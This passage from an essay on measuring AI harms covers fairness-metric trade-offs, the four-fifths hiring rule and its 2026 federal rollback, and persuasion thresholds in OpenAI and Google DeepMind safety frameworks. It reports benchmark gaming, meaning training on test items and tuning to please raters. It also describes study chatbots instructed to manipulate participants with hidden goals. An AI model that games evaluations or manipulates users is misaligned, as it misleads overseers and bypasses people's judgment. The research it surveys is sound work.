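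The base rates are measurements too. Courts and police record only the offenses they find out about, so if police watch one neighborhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often.

A regulator that wants a single fairness limit has to choose one of these numbers. The software in the table would pass a limit of five percentage points on the gap in precision but fail the same limit on the gap in false positive rates. The developer could equalize the false positive rates at 6.7 percent and keep precision at 80 percent, but the software would then flag only about 27 percent of the people in group A who reoffend, down from 80 percent.

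The best choice of measure depends partly on whose interests come first. A defendant who would not reoffend cares most about the false positive rate. A judge deciding how much weight to give a flag needs to know its precision, and people worried about becoming victims may care most about the true positive rate. Analysts can calculate how much each choice disadvantages the others, but they cannot use mathematics to rank these interests.

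The conflict is less severe if regulators accept approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, showed that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models can come close to equality on all three measures, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which the trade-offs were often smaller than the theoretical results suggested.

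Suppose the software had a precision of 85 percent and a true positive rate of 75 percent in group A, and kept both at 80 percent in group B. By the formula, with base rates of 50 and 25 percent, the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 13 points to 7. With Broward County's base rates, it would be only about 1 point. A limit of five points on every measure could therefore be workable in Broward County but not in the first example. However, the developer might have to set a stricter cutoff for flagging people in group A, and some people would consider it unfair to treat defendants with the same score differently.

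Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Most criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some other quantity will have different averages, even if the model satisfies every criterion on the checklist and the base rates are equal. The worst remaining difference shrinks as evaluators add well-chosen criteria, and it might be one that nobody minds. The theorem is a good reason for a regulator to certify that a model passed particular tests rather than that it is "fair," but it is not a reason to skip the tests.

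### Slow harms and uncertain causes

Many social harms develop slowly, but most metrics describe a system at one moment. Rismani and colleagues found that only a few of the papers they reviewed discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring, and those papers tracked energy use or carbon emissions.

Suppose AI-written articles gradually reduce the share of people who trust local newspapers from 60 to 50 percent over five years. An annual survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not reliably detect a two-point fall in a single year. It would detect the full ten-point drop, but only if it had started before the decline began. By the time it did, the newspapers might have lost too many readers to recover.

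The survey would also not show that AI was responsible. Over the same five years, the newspapers might have laid off reporters and politicians might have attacked the press. Even if researchers established that AI-written articles were a cause, the articles might come from a dozen models and hundreds of websites. A threshold for one model would be hard to apply to their combined damage.

Responsibility can also be unclear within a single product, as when a developer trains a model, another company builds it into hiring software, and an employer decides how much to rely on the result. Rismani and colleagues note that a fair dataset does not guarantee a fair system, because harm can come from how the parts interact. If recruiters ignore the software's recommendations only when they favor older applicants, tests of the model will not reveal the problem.

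Usage figures can show where harm is most likely, but not who caused it. Yu and colleagues tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers used it.

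That estimate could help a regulator decide which company to examine first. Yu and colleagues stress that it does not count the teenagers harmed or show that a chatbot caused any harm. A teenager who feels worse after a conversation might have felt worse anyway, and one who got a mediocre reply might otherwise have talked to nobody.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) distinguishes between a harm's likelihood, which developers can estimate from their own data, and its severity, which requires studying the harm's effects outside the company. Those effects may be psychological, social and economic at once, so a single severity score can leave out a lot.

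### When a metric becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes several ways this happens with AI benchmarks. Developers may train a model on data that includes the test questions, publish only their good results, or tune the model to please the people who rate it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares this to teaching to the test, and warns that a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the wording changes slightly.

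A metric can lose its value without anyone cheating, because an adjustment can improve the metric more than it improves people's treatment. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a study of hiring data by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data so that both groups had equal base rates, a common way to reduce bias. They also measured the disparity with data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. The result looked equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained on the audit data.

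Thresholds give a company more reason to aim at the number instead of reducing the harm, because the number can keep its product off the market.

Optimizing for a metric can still do good. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome depends on how extreme the metric's errors can get relative to real differences in quality. Suppose a government compares 100 hiring tools and buys the one with the best fairness score. If the scores' errors are small, the winner is probably fairer than most. If a few developers trained their tools on the test cases and got hugely inflated scores, the winner is probably one of theirs. In the worst case, choosing by the metric gives a worse result than choosing at random.

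Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, makes the more fundamental criticism that benchmarks influence what models appear to be and what their developers try to make. Johnson also argues that a single score presents one culture's values as a neutral standard, and prefers to report the spread of a model's answers to questions about values and compare it with the spread of answers that people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey. This would help with questions such as whether abortion is ever justifiable, where the "correct" average is a matter of opinion. Johnson's argument is less persuasive for speech recognition, where the software misunderstands some speakers more often whether or not anybody measures it.

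### Which problems better measurement can solve

An advocate of metrics can accept most of these criticisms and conclude that social harms need better metrics. Reviewers who rely on judgment also have to decide what counts as demeaning, and they find it just as hard to tell whether a chatbot or something else made a teenager unhappy. A number at least makes errors easier for outsiders to find.

Poor definitions are probably the easiest problem to fix. Evaluators can write down what they mean by a harm, ask affected people what is missing, and compare the results with other tests. Wallach and colleagues concede that persuading the field to do this would take a lot of work. But Desai and colleagues have released data that took about 1,050 hours of computing on specialized chips to collect, so developers can check a new bias test against dozens of others with relatively little work.

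Better data can also bring a metric closer to what users experience. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a test by how often real users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of test requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of those involving hate or toxic language. In a collection of real conversations, these made up 0.05 and 0.14 percent of requests, respectively. That gives an estimated exposure of about one self-harm failure in 91,000 requests of all kinds, and one hate or toxic language failure in 15,000. Accounting for usage therefore widens the gap between the two categories from a factor of about two to about six. Exposure still doesn't measure harm, since one bad reply about self-harm could do more damage than many insults.

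Measuring slow harms takes patience and money more than new mathematics. Someone has to record a baseline before a system spreads, ask the same questions for years, and follow the same people where possible. This will detect some harms that a pre-release test would miss, though often too late to prevent them.

Harm is easier to attribute to an AI system if researchers can compare people who use the system with similar people who do not. A welfare agency could switch on its fraud software in ten randomly chosen offices and leave it off in ten others. Researchers have also used random assignment to study manipulation by chatbots. Such comparisons work much less well for trust in newspapers, because no town is free of AI-written articles. When a harm spreads through a whole society, better measurement may narrow the range of plausible causes but never isolate the contribution of one company's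 model.

Regulators can limit the damage from Goodhart's law by keeping some test questions secret, replacing them often, and checking results against a different kind of evidence, as with the audit data on hiring. They would have to keep doing this as long as companies had a reason to target the metric. A harm is also harder to disguise when it has several good metrics instead of one, though the theorem about checklists still applies.

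Better measurement cannot remove the conflict between fairness criteria when base rates differ, except in the unrealistic case of perfect prediction. Nor can it determine how much harm is acceptable. Truong and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that produces offensive content 1 percent of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not in a mental health service. A larger test might establish that the true rate is 0.8 percent, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is low enough for people who come to the service in distress.

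## The four-fifths rule in hiring

Regulators have more experience with numerical thresholds in hiring than in most other areas of social harm. Since 1978, US agencies have compared the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. They have generally looked more closely when one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Developers of hiring software later adopted the same threshold, often without the rest of the legal test.

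### A rule of thumb from 1978

The rule grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about a power company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this kind of exclusion, which lawyers call disparate impact, violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

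Agencies then needed a way to decide which hiring tests deserved their attention. The figure of 80 percent came from California. According to the testing consultant Dan Biddle, in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), some members of a state advisory committee in the early 1970s wanted 70 percent and others wanted 90, so they compromised. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the figure in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The formula is:

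$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the group with the highest rate}}$$

If a company hires 30 percent of the men who apply and 21 percent of the women, the women's hiring rate is 70 percent of the men's, and agencies would generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact.

The Guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. In 1979 the agencies gave the example of an employer that selects 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.67, but the agencies considered the numbers too small to support a conclusion. They also said the rule was "not intended as a legal definition."

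The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes three steps in a disparate-impact lawsuit. First, the plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, it can lose by refusing to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. A ratio below 0.8 is evidence only for the first step.

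The ratio nevertheless strongly affects what employers do. Under the Guidelines, employers do not have to study whether a test is valid unless it has an adverse impact. A validity study is expensive, and the Office of Legal Counsel counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items that an employer has to document, depending on the kind of study. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 can usually skip the study and its documentation.

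In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court made clear that a low ratio does not decide a case by itself. New Haven had thrown out the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than others. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates and 3 of 8 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.59 times the white rate. The Court agreed that the city faced a plausible claim of disparate impact. But it held that the statistics alone were far from strong evidence that the city would have lost, and that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

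### Three sets of applicants

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, and it compares the people selected but not the people rejected. To check whether chance could explain a gap, statisticians divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two groups' selection rates, *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* above 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level, which means that a gap that large in either direction would occur less than one time in 20 if both groups had the same chance of selection.

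The table applies both tests to three invented employers.

| Employer | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | *z* | Rejected, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 50 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 0.76 | Fails | 1.7 | 50% and 62% |
| Retail chain | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,100 of 10,000 | 0.82 | Passes | 12.8 | 50% and 59% |
| Warehouse | 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Passes | 7.5 | 2% and 10% |

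The small firm fails the four-fifths rule, although its gap is not statistically significant. It would have passed if it had selected two more people from group B. A 95 percent confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 0.55 to 1.04, so the data are consistent with both severe discrimination and no discrimination.

The retail chain passes, although chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two groups' selection rates. If it had selected group B at the same rate as group A, another 900 people from group B would have gone forward. The large number of applicants makes the estimated ratio of selection rates precise, with an interval of about 0.80 to 0.85.

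The warehouse uses software only to screen out people it considers clearly unsuitable. Its selection rates pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, yet the software rejects people from group B five times as often as people from group A. The rule allows a gap of up to one-fifth of the highest selection rate, so the allowed gap in percentage points is larger when most people are selected. If the top rate were 98 percent, a group with a rate of 78.4 percent would still pass, although its members would be almost 11 times as likely to be rejected as those in the top group. If the top rate were 5 percent, a gap of more than one percentage point would fail.

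A federal appeals court considered a similar pattern in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. About 99 percent of Black officers and an even larger share of white officers passed, so the ratio of the two pass rates was close to 1. The court held that the difference was statistically significant and that this was enough for the first step of a disparate impact case.

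Statistical significance can't simply replace the ratio, though. If the retail chain selected 50 percent of group A and 48.5 percent of group B, the difference would be statistically significant (*z* = 2.1) even though the ratio would be 0.97. With software that screens millions of applicants, even smaller differences would be significant. The Guidelines let agencies consider both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence, so these cases are a stronger objection to using 0.8 alone than to the Guidelines as written.

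### Who counts as an applicant

The ratio also depends on which applicants are counted. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the employer first excludes anyone with a recent gap in employment. That leaves 800 men and 600 women. The employer's software then selects 400 of the men and 270 of the women. Among the people the software scored, the selection rates are 50 percent for men and 45 percent for women, and the ratio is 0.90. Among everyone who applied, the rates are 40 and 27 percent, and the ratio is 0.68.

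The software vendor could truthfully report the higher figure. Using several tools in sequence makes this problem worse, because small disadvantages multiply. If three tools each have a ratio of 0.85, each one passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.61.

An employer's hiring process can also satisfy the four-fifths rule overall while one of its steps fails it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones, and argued that this final result excused the test. The Supreme Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and the Black candidates who had failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of others.

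Combining different jobs can create a gap in selection rates that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a company selects half of the men and half of the women who apply for warehouse work, and a fifth of each for office work. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the warehouse, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the office, the company selects 44 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women overall, a ratio of 0.59.

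The choice of groups matters in a similar way. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and an employer selects 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Comparing men with women gives a ratio of 0.91, and so does comparing white with Black applicants. But comparing Black women with either of the groups selected most often gives a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. The agencies said in 1979 that employers did not have to compare groups defined by both race and sex. The Guidelines also do not cover age or disability.

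### How software turned the signal into a verdict

Computer scientists who wanted a precise definition of discrimination took one from the four-fifths rule. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler et al., 2015) defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the ratio between two groups was 0.8 or lower. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for developers, uses "disparate impact" as the name of the ratio itself. A developer could easily conclude that a model with a ratio of 0.83 had passed a legal test, although the ratio does not show whether the model measures anything relevant to the job.

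Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object to this use of the rule in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*. They call it epistemic trespassing, meaning that experts in one field make judgments in another without the necessary knowledge. Their criticism seems right about the law, but developers needed a threshold, and 0.8 was already available and had the government's backing.

Rismani and colleagues found that 87.5 percent of fairness measures assess a model or its output, whereas hiring law governs what an employer does.

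Some vendors apply the rule while developing their software. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined what 18 vendors of hiring assessments said publicly about their products. Several described testing a model for adverse impact, removing inputs that contributed to it, and retraining the model. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, so vendors have to change the model for all applicants.

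This practice can help qualified people without harming the employer, for example by removing points for having played lacrosse when lacrosse has nothing to do with the job. But a vendor that stops as soon as the ratio reaches 0.8 may leave other irrelevant inputs in place. The vendor also calculates the ratio from its test data, and the ratio may be lower among a particular employer's applicants.

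### New York City's published ratios

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires published audits but sets no minimum ratio, so even a ratio of 0.4 would not violate it. The audits do cover combinations of sex and race, so they could reveal the disadvantage to Black women in the example above.

A published audit can also look acceptable when an employer's actual choices fail the four-fifths rule. Many tools give applicants a score, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that follow bell curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82, which is just above the rule's threshold of 0.8. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent of applicants would take about 6.3 percent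 of one group and 3.7 percent of the other, a ratio of about 0.6.

Few employers have published audit reports or the notices that are supposed to tell applicants about a tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, less than 5 percent of employers in each case.

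Outsiders cannot tell how many of the employers with missing audits broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify and do not have to disclose their decision. A missing audit could therefore mean a violation, a tool outside the law's scope, or no tool at all, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

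Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. That figure is not in the law, but employers know it from federal practice. A company with a lower ratio could avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not apply. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence of how hiring tools usually perform.

In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's office audited how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

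Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing this law because rejected applicants rarely know whether software played a part in the decision. The penalties are also small, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. A legal limit on the ratio would not have fixed these problems, and it would have given employers even more reason to decide that their tools were outside the law.

### Federal enforcement in late 2026

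The federal government has largely stopped enforcing Title VII's ban on disparate impact, which remains law. In January 2025, the EEOC took down 2023 guidance that explained how the four-fifths rule applied to AI and warned employers that it was only a rule of thumb. That April, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to deprioritize disparate impact cases (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In September 2025, the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints, leaving workers to sue on their own.

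On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, they pressure employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. The office would treat disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and an employer would need to show only that its practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice caused the gap between groups and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one.

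Under that standard, even a ratio of 0.5 might have little effect if the employer could give a plausible reason for using its software. The Office of Legal Counsel also considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, a vendor that retrained a model to raise its ratio to 0.8 could be breaking the law.

The worry about pressure has some merit. Adjusting who gets hired can be cheaper than proving that a test is valid, and New Haven did discard its exam results. But the Guidelines do not require equal outcomes, since an employer may keep a test with a low ratio if it can show that the test is valid. The opinion does not discuss the four-fifths ratio, even though the ratio reduces the pressure on employers because agencies generally disregard smaller gaps.

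In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact law, arguing that it applies the right test to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to hiring software. Employers also have good reason to check whether their software meets this test, since they lose good workers when it rejects qualified people for irrelevant reasons.

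Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be related to the job. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. The EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

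Employers must still keep the data needed to calculate the ratio, even though their main regulator wants to abandon it. In June 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office extended approval for the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers. The EEOC has also voted 2–1 to propose ending the separate reports that large employers file on the race and sex of their workforces, but the law firm Seyfarth notes that those reports remain mandatory until there is a final rule.

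Neither the opinion nor a rescission would change Title VII. The EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule has never bound the courts. Workers can still bring private disparate impact claims and claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Illinois, for example, has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in hiring since January 2026. An employer that stopped checking its software because of the opinion could therefore still lose in court. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers.

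The Office of Legal Counsel did not address age discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide case claiming that screening software from the company Workday had a disparate impact on them.

### The value of a cheap signal

The rule gave employers, workers and agencies the same starting point for an argument. Anyone who knows how many people from each of two groups applied, and how many the employer selected, can calculate the ratio. This makes it practical to check thousands of hiring procedures and examine only some of them closely. The EEOC could not have taken them all to court. It filed only about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the 2026 fiscal year, by the law firm Littler's preliminary count.

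It is much harder to say whether the number itself reduced discrimination, because employers faced the threat of lawsuits, the costs of validation and changing social attitudes at the same time. The rule probably led some of them to examine tests they would otherwise have left alone, but it also gave them a reason to aim for a ratio of 0.8 and no higher.

The ratio's most serious flaw is that it doesn't measure whether a selection procedure is good. A lottery that ignored qualifications would have an expected ratio of 1, while a useful test of lifting strength for a warehouse job might have a ratio of 0.6. The ratio also compares only selection rates, so a tool can pass even if it rejects qualified people from one group more often. Equalizing both selection rates and these error rates is often impossible when the groups differ in qualifications.

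Some of the other weaknesses are easy to fix. Employers could publish the number of applicants and a confidence interval with each ratio, compare rejection rates as well as selection rates, and report results for each stage and for the whole process. New York's audits must already include the number of people assessed in each group, so outsiders can calculate some of these figures themselves.

Even with these additions, a low ratio should still lead to an inquiry into what the software measures, whether the job requires it, and whether another method would work equally well. When a federal agency declines to investigate, the task falls to rejected applicants, who know their own results but usually have to sue to learn other applicants' results.

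## Whether manipulation can have a threshold

Manipulation has no obvious unit to count, unlike hiring, where regulators can count applicants and job offers. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind dealt with this difficulty in opposite ways. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it must test for before releasing a model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list, then measured how far one of its models could change people's minds.

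### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and much of it is harmless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons and lets them think, from manipulation, which is an attempt to bypass their reasoning. A chatbot uses rational persuasion if it shows a smoker the figures on lung cancer. It uses manipulation if it exaggerates the danger to make him panic, or falsely tells him that a treatment will be unavailable tomorrow.

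Manipulation can do harm in two ways. Process harm occurs whenever a system tries to bypass someone's judgment, even if the person ignores the attempt. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. A chatbot that frightens a user into buying a useless supplement does both. One that frightens a smoker into quitting does process harm, though the outcome is good.

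A developer can look for process harm by counting manipulative messages in transcripts, but to measure outcome harm it has to find out what people went on to believe or do. Lawmakers have mostly focused on outcomes. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach.

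### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. At the highest level, Critical, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company replaced that version in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a risk only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

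- plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm
- measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm would be very large
- net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it

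OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

OpenAI commits to testing its major new models for each risk it tracks and to publishing information about the results. A model that reaches the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level must have them during development. None of these commitments now covers persuasion.

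OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion," but doesn't specify which criteria they fail. It also says that many of the problems require solutions "at a systemic or societal level," and mentions its work with C2PA, a group that sets technical standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it adds that it will handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

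Persuasion probably doesn't meet the severity criterion in most cases where the harm can be calculated. Suppose a dishonest company used a chatbot to promote a bad investment to 10 million people, and an extra 10 percent of them lost $500 each. The total loss would be $500 million, or $50 billion if the chatbot reached a billion people, which is still below OpenAI's threshold. A manipulated election could do more damage, but there is no agreed way to express that damage in dollars or deaths.

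The last criterion excludes harms that develop slowly and that society might still repair, such as a gradual loss of trust in public institutions. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, widened their thresholds to cover gradual harm. OpenAI's criteria are a poor guide to which harms matter, though they are a reasonable way to choose what to test because they suit dangers that a company can test for before release and reduce by withholding a model.

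OpenAI could have made persuasion a "Research Category" instead of removing it. These categories cover risks that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. They include nuclear weapons, although OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this excuses the company. Mowshowitz particularly objects that persuasion is not even a Research Category. Fortune (2025) reported that other critics also singled out the removal of persuasion.

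The objection seems right, because difficulty in measuring a risk is a reason to study it. The societal measures OpenAI mentions also address only part of the problem. A record of where an image came from can expose a fake photograph, but it doesn't protect someone from manipulation in a private conversation with a chatbot they already know is a machine.

OpenAI's remaining rules mostly cover how its models are used. The ban on political campaigning, for example, applies whether or not a campaign changes any votes, so the company can enforce it without measuring harm. The main loss is that the framework no longer commits OpenAI to finding out whether each new model is more persuasive than the last, or to telling the public what it finds.

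OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had paused work on Astra because of that evidence. Nothing in the April 2025 framework would make OpenAI pause over a sharp rise in persuasive ability.

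OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether persuasion will return. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra as Critical. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, said OpenAI was working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, but that framework may be separate from the new version.

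### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels," at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation. The same update, according to Google DeepMind (2025), sharpened the definitions of its levels to focus on the most serious threats. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale." "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. This baseline avoids the drift that Raman and colleagues warned about, in which each new model looks acceptable compared with the previous one.

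Two evaluators applying the definition could reasonably disagree about what counts as a substantial change in belief, which contexts are high-stakes, or how much harm is severe. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested one model for manipulation. Of the 610 people it recruited online, 421 talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read cards with common arguments.

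On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro changed beliefs and behavior more than the cards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the earlier model, but the company found no significant difference in how successful the two models were. It concluded that the results "did not near alert thresholds" and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

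A study with 200 people per model could easily miss a moderate difference between two models. If about half the participants changed their minds, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 14 percentage points.

Google DeepMind's account of the manipulation test gives no numerical value for the alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how much more persuasive Gemini 3 Pro would have to become before the company took a closer look. The company reports more about the cybersecurity test, in which the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, enough to pass that test's alert threshold, but none of 13 more realistic ones.

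The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes alert thresholds only in general terms. It also allows the company to change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That flexibility makes sense while the tests are new, but it lets the company change the threshold once it has a product to release. Outsiders cannot check for that if they do not know what the original threshold was.

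The April version keeps the wording of the manipulation level and still calls it exploratory. It adds no lower level for manipulation, though it does for some other dangers, including weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. A model that misled millions of people in moderately harmful ways might therefore not reach any level.

Google DeepMind shares some of OpenAI's views about manipulation. It says the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. It treats these as reasons not to require very costly protection against theft of the model, but it still tests for the capability. This is the more sensible approach, because society can prepare its defenses better if somebody measures what models can do.

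### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger test of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The experiments in each country covered public policy, personal finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, Americans might consider whether their government should stop funding public broadcasters, and Indians whether theirs should replace farm subsidies with cash payments. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

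The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. One group talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The second group's chatbot also had a hidden goal, but it had no instructions to manipulate and was supposed to avoid deception and invented facts. These conversations lasted at least five exchanges. The control group had no chatbot and instead turned over flip cards, which also favored one side.

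Afterward, participants gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser, or putting some of a small bonus toward a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who had opposed the chatbot's or cards' position crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance, for instance from 60 to 80.

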